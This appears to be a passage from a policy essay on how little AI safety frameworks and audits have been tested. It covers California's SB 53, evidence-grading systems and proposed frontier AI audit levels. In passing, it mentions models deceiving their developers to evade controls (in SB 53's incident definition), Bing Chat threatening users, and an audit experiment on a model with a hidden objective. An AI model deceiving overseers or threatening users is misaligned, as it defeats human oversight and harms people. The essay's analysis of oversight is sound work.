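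OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. One of its staff pointed out that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be more useful than access to Slack for testing a model, but the best evidence of what the company would have done without its framework is probably in what employees told each other before a decision.

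More access also wouldn't guarantee a test of the framework. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. According to NPR, the assessors work on how to prevent models from misbehaving and how to catch them when they do. That could show whether OpenAI's safeguards work without showing whether the company adopted them because of its framework.

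*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties might make an evaluator too harsh, while dependence on a company for access might make one too lenient. METR's record is some evidence against the second worry, because it criticised Anthropic's risk reports several times and still got more access for its later review, though with redactions in what it could publish.

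The recent programmes count against the third premise, because OpenAI would not have allowed outside scrutiny if companies had nothing to gain from it. It did so after a very public incident, which suggests that the incentives can change quickly when the public starts to doubt a company's assurances.

### Frameworks as a source of legitimacy

Companies may want a framework for reasons that have little to do with its effects. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper. The resulting legitimacy helps them get money, customers and freedom from interference. When the official rules fit badly with daily work, organisations "decouple" the two, so that the rules stay on paper while staff carry on much as before.

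The theory of decoupling also predicts a lack of testing. Close inspection might reveal the gap between a decoupled organisation's rules and its work, so the organisation tries to minimise inspection or make it ceremonial. It also prefers to count things that don't reveal the gap. A hospital can report how many patients it treated instead of how many it cured, and an AI developer can report how many risk assessments it completed. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since managers can sincerely believe in a framework that never affects a release.

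In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how inspection can become a ritual. Auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. A clean audit reassures people who may know little about what the auditor examined. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more or better audits and seldom ask whether auditing works. Power also saw the opposite danger, that audits can affect the work too much, with staff concentrating on whatever the auditor can measure.

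Several cases seem to fit these theories. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, so it can't show that any particular AI product is safe. The inquiry into the Nimrod accident recommended better safety cases under a new name. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

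But these cases don't prove the theory. The air force may have needed better safety cases. Formal safety programmes aren't always rituals, either. Random inspections in California reduced injuries, and certified American workplaces appear to have become safer. An untested framework may be decoupled from practice, or people may follow it conscientiously and never have thought to test it.

Habli and colleagues warned in 2021 that safety cases risked a "crisis of legitimacy" without good evidence of their value. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that a respected method can keep its legitimacy without such evidence. So far, their theory fits events better, because AI developers adopted safety cases a few years after the warning, when the evidence was still weak.

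Researchers could distinguish a search for legitimacy from honest neglect by watching what organisations do when testing becomes easy or the result is bad.

| Situation | If the framework mainly provides legitimacy | If people simply neglected to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside group offers a free test of its effect | The organisation declines, or allows a check of documents only | The organisation usually accepts |
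| A sound test finds no effect | The organisation keeps the framework and changes little except the wording | The organisation changes its practice or drops the framework |
| The framework conflicts with a launch date | The launch goes ahead and staff complete the paperwork afterwards | The framework sometimes delays the launch |

A company's refusal to be tested would be hard to interpret by itself, because the company may have real secrets to protect. Researchers could offer free tests to many companies and promise a random half of them that the results would stay confidential. If far more companies accepted the confidential offer, fear of a public failure would be a likely reason for the lack of published tests. If most companies in both groups refused, the cause could be decoupling or the demands on staff time, and researchers would need to study how the companies make decisions. The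 experiment would work for the many employers and lenders that use AI, but there are too few frontier developers.

### Youth, unclear concepts and expert advice

The most charitable explanation is that the field is young. Frontier safety frameworks are too new for anyone to have followed their effects for even five years. The field's youth also helps explain why researchers lack agreed measures and a shared record of incidents.

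The field's youth may not be the main reason tests are rare, because testing does not always become common as a field matures. Safety cases went almost untested for six decades. By contrast, researchers published a study of the surgical checklist's effect on deaths in 2009, about a year after the World Health Organization launched it.

Part of the difference is difficulty. Surgical complications are common and nuclear accidents are rare, so surgeons can learn within months what a nuclear regulator might not learn in a century. But researchers don't need accidents to test whether reviewers notice planted errors. They had plenty of time to do this easier work and didn't, which is better evidence that incentives explain the lack of testing than anything in the short history of AI.

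A researcher doesn't need a theory of fairness to count how many teams rejected a dataset or delayed a release. Measuring whether a tool has increased fairness is harder because, as Berman and colleagues note, people disagree about what fairness means. Some researchers might argue that concepts have to come before tests, which is a fair point for goals like this.

More work on concepts doesn't necessarily lead to tests either. Habli and colleagues conclude that two decades of work on the notation, software and formal logic of safety cases brought no new theoretical understanding. They also point out that around 1995 researchers were already discussing automation and how to calculate confidence. An early test might have shown those researchers which of these ideas were worth pursuing.

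People may also regard expert advice as sufficient. Sometimes they are right to act on it, especially when waiting for a trial would be dangerous. Habli and colleagues cite the debate over face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, defended careful reasoning from many kinds of evidence. Experts can also find obvious faults in a framework quickly and cheaply, before anyone spends years on a trial.

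Experts can easily miss faults that a simple test would reveal. For NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence, all proposed by specialists. Nine gave implausible results when the inputs were changed, a test the proposers could have run before publishing.

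## What evidence a framework should have to show

Governments have started to require frameworks before anyone has tested them. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California created a registry of AI auditors and standards for the organisations that employ them. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should place evaluators inside the companies and what should count as an adequate audit, CalMatters reports.

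Legislators need a standard for how much evidence, and what kind, a framework must have before they recommend or require it. A strict standard requires proof that the framework reduces harm. An evidence-producing standard allows rules without that proof if the rules make developers disclose what researchers need to know. A graded standard requires more evidence for frameworks that are more costly or binding.

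### The argument for strict proof

The strict position rests on two premises:

1. An untested framework may waste effort or give people false assurance.
2. A legal requirement spreads those costs to every organisation it covers.
3. Therefore, no government should require a framework until someone has shown that it reduces harm.

Untested frameworks sometimes waste effort. In the experiment on the ACM code of ethics, developers who read it made much the same choices as those who didn't. False assurance can be worse, because people who believe someone has checked a system may stop looking for faults themselves. Haddon-Cave thought British military safety cases had this effect.

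A framework gives false assurance only if somebody relies on it. A government can require an audit and still hold the company fully liable for accidents. Legislators therefore need less evidence to require a framework than to relax other precautions for companies that comply with it. In practice, it is hard to require a framework without encouraging people to rely on it, because companies will advertise any certificate they get.

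A legal requirement spreads the costs and can make them last, because auditors who earn their living from a compulsory audit have a reason to defend it whether or not it works. But the requirement also spreads any benefits, including to the customers of companies that would never have volunteered. It can make a test possible too, if the law covers some organisations before others.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because waiting for proof can also be costly. On average, requiring a framework pays if

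p × B > C + (1 − p) × F, which gives p > (C + F) / (B + F)

Whether a framework is worth requiring depends on the chance that it works, the harm it would then prevent, the cost of following it, and the harm from false assurance if it doesn't work. Suppose following it costs $2 million and false assurance would cause $1 million of harm. If a working framework would prevent $29 million of harm, requiring it is worthwhile as long as it has more than a 10% chance of working. If it would prevent only $3 million of harm, the chance has to be above 75%. A strict standard requires near certainty in both cases.

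The calculation leaves out the option of testing the framework first. When a test is quick and cheap, testing is usually better than requiring the framework immediately or rejecting it. The strict standard therefore makes sense for a framework whose effect researchers could measure in a few months. It is a poor rule for frameworks meant to prevent very rare disasters, because researchers may never be able to measure such a framework's effect, and the standard would then block it permanently.

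The strict standard also gives some companies a reason to prevent tests. If governments can regulate only after a successful test, a developer that opposes regulation can delay it by keeping its data private.

### Evidence of a risk and evidence of a remedy

Prominent calls for evidence-based AI policy mostly ask for better evidence that a risk exists, rather than evidence that a framework reduces it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani, an AI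 researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

A government could have strong evidence that AI helps criminals break into computers, but no evidence that audits prevent this. A trial could also show that a review procedure makes companies delay flawed releases, even if no one yet knows how much harm those flaws would have done.

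Bommasani and his co-authors would allow many modest rules without strong evidence, which they ask for only before a government commits itself heavily. In 2025, he and 19 co-authors developed this position in *Science*, arguing that policy should both use evidence and help produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also want governments to help experts reach a scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*.

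The *Science* article favours remedies with good evidence behind them, such as making ordinary software harder to attack. That would help whether or not AI adds much to the danger. This is good advice where a remedy like this exists, but few frameworks for AI developers have that kind of evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but governments can make the dilemma less severe by choosing measures that are easy to undo. For example, a rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it is less likely to become entrenched.

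### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit *what* developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit *how* they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

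They propose 15 such measures. Nine require developers to register or document things such as risk assessments, security measures or shutdown plans. The others include government AI institutes, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15, while the United States had only a government AI institute.

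Their main argument is that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will neglect some dangers. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report that would have helped others learn from them. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

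Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more research in order to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. These are good reasons to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The tobacco comparison also concerns evidence of harm, so we can learn little from it about whether a particular safety framework would reduce harm from AI.

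Frameworks can be judged partly by how they affect what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues conclude that companies will suppress such records unless the law requires them. But a legal requirement might lead engineers to describe dangers vaguely. A researcher could check this by comparing what engineers tell a confidential interviewer with what they write in the official assessment.

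Most safety frameworks tell developers how to work, which makes them process rules, so they would escape the strict standard if it applied only to substantive rules. Exempting them all would be too generous. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which is believable for a short form, but an annual audit costs much more and can give false assurance.

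A process rule may also produce very little evidence. For example, few employers published audits under New York City's law on hiring tools, and some of those audits used no data from real applicants. Casper and colleagues would say that documentation needs outside scrutiny, and they propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Still, a legislator who defends a rule because it will produce evidence should say in advance what question the evidence will be used to answer. If the evidence isn't enough to answer that question after a few years, this defence of the rule has failed.

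### California's experiment with SB 53

California's SB 53 is the best-known attempt to act first and collect evidence afterwards. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, and an analysis for the California Assembly describes it as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch". It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows the main duties, taken from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

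| What the developer must provide | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework (large developers) | Reviewed every year, with any major change published and justified within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| A transparency report on each new model, with risk assessments from large developers | By the time of release | The public, with redactions |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
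| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, which will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 |

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, rather than specifying how safe their models must be, but legally requires them to follow what they set. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, explains that because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they say. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto.

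This compromise has unusually broad support. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls the state a test bed whose disclosures could inform later policy. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The law is better described as a cautious response to harms that are still largely hypothetical, because its central concept is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

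#### What the state can verify

State officials can easily check whether a developer has published its documents on time and whether one document contradicts another. They also receive incident reports and whistleblower complaints. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, which could help a later investigation.

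Verifying that a developer tested its model well is much harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, quotes the governor's working group, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The state's new auditor laws could help if the auditors are good.

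#### Whether the data could show an effect

The data from SB 53 will probably never show whether the law reduces harm. The law covered all the large developers at once, so there is no group that came under it later to compare them with. There is also no comparable record of incidents from before the law, and several developers already had safety frameworks by then.

The definition of an incident makes this worse, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Even a very effective law could only reduce a number already close to zero. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such cases could be common enough to count, but the count would include only those the developer noticed and judged serious.

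The yearly public totals will be anonymous, which protects companies but prevents outsiders from linking an incident to a particular framework. The total could also rise just because more companies came under the law or developers got better at noticing problems.

The law could still support a more modest test. A developer's published risk assessment is in effect a prediction. If a developer assesses a model's risk of hacking as low, and the model then breaks into another company's systems, the assessment was probably wrong. Officials with access to the full reports could count how often this happens for each developer. That would test whether the assessments are accurate, but not whether the law made them more accurate.

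California could make the data much more useful by also collecting less serious incidents and the number of runs in which they occurred. The Carnegie report recommends ensuring that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could also give researchers confidential access to the individual reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was too early to assess how laws like SB 53 would affect outcomes. More time will help only if the state collects data that can show those effects.

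### Graded standards in education and medicine

Schools and hospitals also have to choose between methods with incomplete evidence, and several public bodies have developed ways to grade that evidence. Berman and colleagues suggest the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse as a model for responsible-AI tools. Its reviewers rate existing studies of teaching methods. A well-run randomised trial that keeps most of its participants gets the top rating. A study without random assignment can get the second-highest rating if its groups were similar at the start.

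American education law turns such ratings into four levels of evidence: strong, moderate, promising, and a reasoned case for why the method should work. The clearinghouse reserves "strong" for a statistically significant benefit in a top-rated study, with at least 350 students at more than one site and no stronger evidence against the method. Schools can spend certain federal improvement funds only on methods that meet one of the top three levels. In other cases, they can try a method backed only by a reasoned case, as long as someone is studying its effects.

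Most AI frameworks would reach the lowest of these levels at best. Boyd's randomised datasheet experiment, for example, was too small to give a statistically significant result. Berman and colleagues recommend that a tool's creators at least write out how it is supposed to work and list what else could explain an apparent success. If a full evaluation is impossible, they suggest looking for signs that predict effective use, such as a company's general approach to risk.

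Medical researchers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, small samples or conflicting results. They can raise it for a large effect, such as a treatment that at least halves a risk.

The surgical checklist shows how this works. The first international study compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so its evidence starts at low certainty. Deaths fell by slightly less than half, just below the usual threshold for a large effect. The disappointing results from Ontario would count against the checklist, and the randomised trial in Norway would count in its favour. A reviewer might reasonably rate the certainty that the checklist prevents deaths as low or moderate.

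GRADE keeps its rating of the evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on costs, side effects and what patients value. It usually discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence but allows exceptions, such as for a treatment that may help a patient whose life is in danger.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets evidence requirements for digital health products according to what they do. A program that only saves staff time is in tier A, an app that helps people manage their own health is in tier B, and software that diagnoses or treats disease is in tier C, which requires the most evidence of effectiveness. NICE can also recommend a promising product for early use while its makers collect more evidence.

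The UK Medical Research Council's guidance on complex interventions covers programmes that have many interacting parts, as most safety frameworks do. It divides the research into four phases rather than assigning grades. Researchers develop the programme, check whether a study is feasible, evaluate the programme and put it into practice, and they can return to an earlier phase when something goes wrong. Throughout, they develop and test a theory of how the programme works, which the guidance calls a programme theory. They also ask how the setting affects the result, because a programme may work in one hospital and fail in another.

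All of these systems need studies to grade and people to grade them. AI safety has few such studies and no equivalent body to grade them. A legislator also can't determine from a grade alone how much evidence is enough. Education officials had to decide that "promising" evidence was enough for school improvement funds, and someone would have to make a similar decision about audits.

### An untested proposal for auditing frontier AI

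Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. The levels grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, based on what the auditors could see and how far they had to trust the company. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

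One proposal would have auditors examine the whole organisation, including its public products, how it makes decisions and how it uses unreleased models. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Another body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

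These precautions are sensible and address several weaknesses in New York's hiring audits. Current AI practice and the experience of other industries make them plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether a higher assurance level leads auditors to find more problems. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI and could benefit if companies had to commission audits. To their credit, Brundage and colleagues call for pilots of the higher levels and independent checks on audit quality.

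In the hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the team without inside access failed, which suggests that access matters. Researchers could test the access levels by planting faults in a company's models and records, then randomly assigning audit teams to level 1 or level 2. If both groups found the same share of the faults, the extra access would be hard to justify. Such a test is worth running before relying on audits because, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes, it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

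### Three cases

The three standards give different answers for a cheap template, a costly audit and a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe.

| Standard | Dataset documentation template | Mandatory annual audit | Promise to halt development of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Don't require it until studies show less harm | Don't require it until studies show less harm | Never require it, because no study could show fewer catastrophes |
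| Evidence-producing | Require it and publish the results | Require it and make auditors report what they find | Require disclosure of thresholds and test results, but perhaps not the halt itself |
| Graded | Require it after a successful experiment on decisions | Run pilots first, then require the audits that find real faults | Require it if the steps leading to a halt work in tests, and review it regularly |

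#### A cheap template

Suppose a government wants developers to complete a template for 1,000 datasets a year, and each one takes ten hours. That is 10,000 hours of work a year, or between five and six full-time jobs. If engineers without the template choose unsuitable data 20% of the time, an experiment with about 200 engineers in each group would usually detect a fall to 10% among engineers with the template. At an hour per engineer, the experiment would take only about 400 hours of their time.

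This experiment should come first, and supporters of all three standards could agree to it. They would disagree about what to do if it succeeded. Supporters of the strict standard would still want evidence that fewer people lost a job or a loan, while supporters of the graded standard would accept the better decisions as enough because the template is such a small burden. Under the evidence-producing standard, the government could require the template without the experiment, but researchers would then lose the comparison group. Any damage from choosing the wrong standard would be small and easy to undo.

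#### A costly audit

The disagreement over audits is more serious, because audits are expensive and customers may rely on them. Under the strict standard, Illinois should have waited. Supporters of that standard could point to New York, where a compulsory audit has produced no evidence of less discrimination.

Random safety inspections in California reduced workplace injuries, which shows that outside checks can prevent harm when inspectors know what to look for and can order repairs. A reviewer using GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, would give this result less weight for AI, because a hidden flaw in a model is harder to see than a missing guard rail.

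A graded standard would start with the share of planted faults that auditors find. If they found only one in ten, a government should not require the audit in its current form. If they found eight in ten, the government would still need to know whether companies fix the faults auditors find. Companies have publicly responded to few of the serious problems that outsiders found, so a law might have to require repairs as well as audits.

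Supporters of the evidence-producing standard would reply that companies may not allow realistic pilots unless the law requires them to. This is a fair point, since outsiders can't plant faults in a company's records without its help. A legislature could meet both concerns by requiring companies to take part in pilots for two years, then deciding whether to require permanent audits.

#### A promise about a catastrophe that has never happened

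Some frontier developers promise to halt development if a model could create new ways to cause mass harm. A government might want to make that promise compulsory. Nobody can show that doing so would reduce the number of AI catastrophes, because none have happened. A standard that demands such proof would therefore rule out the requirement, however sensible it is.

Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substantive rules only partly answers the question. A duty to publish the threshold and the test results is a process rule, which they would support now. A duty to halt is a substantive rule, and they allow that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone such rules. Graded standards don't settle it either. NICE asks for more evidence when the stakes for patients are higher, while under GRADE weaker evidence is sometimes enough because a life is in danger.

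Researchers can still test the steps that lead to a halt. They could check whether the developer's tests detect the dangerous ability in a model that has it. A company could also run a drill in which its safety team receives realistic results showing that a model has crossed the threshold, and managers don't know that the results are invented. If launch preparations continue, the company would probably break its promise to halt in a real case. If they stop, that is encouraging, although stopping for a day is much easier than halting for a year.

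Even a perfect drill can't settle the largest uncertainty, which is how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A working promise that halved that chance would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year. If requiring the promise causes delays that cost $100 million a year, and false assurance would cost another $50 million a year if the promise didn't work, then it is worth requiring if it has more than about a 27% chance of working. But if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, a working promise prevents only $5 million of harm a year, which is less than the cost of the delays.

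Part of this disagreement is therefore about facts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of such risks is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. If they are right, the calculation can't justify either the promise or a refusal, because both assume something about how likely the catastrophe is.

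#### The value judgement

The rest of the disagreement is about who should bear the harm from a mistake. Supporters of the strict standard worry more that a government will require a useless framework, which would cost developers money and may make their customers wait longer for useful products. Supporters of early regulation worry more that it will reject a framework that works, which may harm people who never used the product or agreed to the risk.

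Two legislators who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to require an audit. Suppose an audit costs companies $4 million, would prevent $10 million of harm to the public if it works, and would cause $2 million of harm through false assurance if it doesn't. The first legislator counts all of these dollars equally, so he should require the audit only if its chance of working is above 50%. The second thinks harm to the public, who had no say, should count three times as much as companies' costs, so her threshold is only about 28%. If the best evidence suggests a 40% chance, the first should vote against the audit and the second should vote for it.
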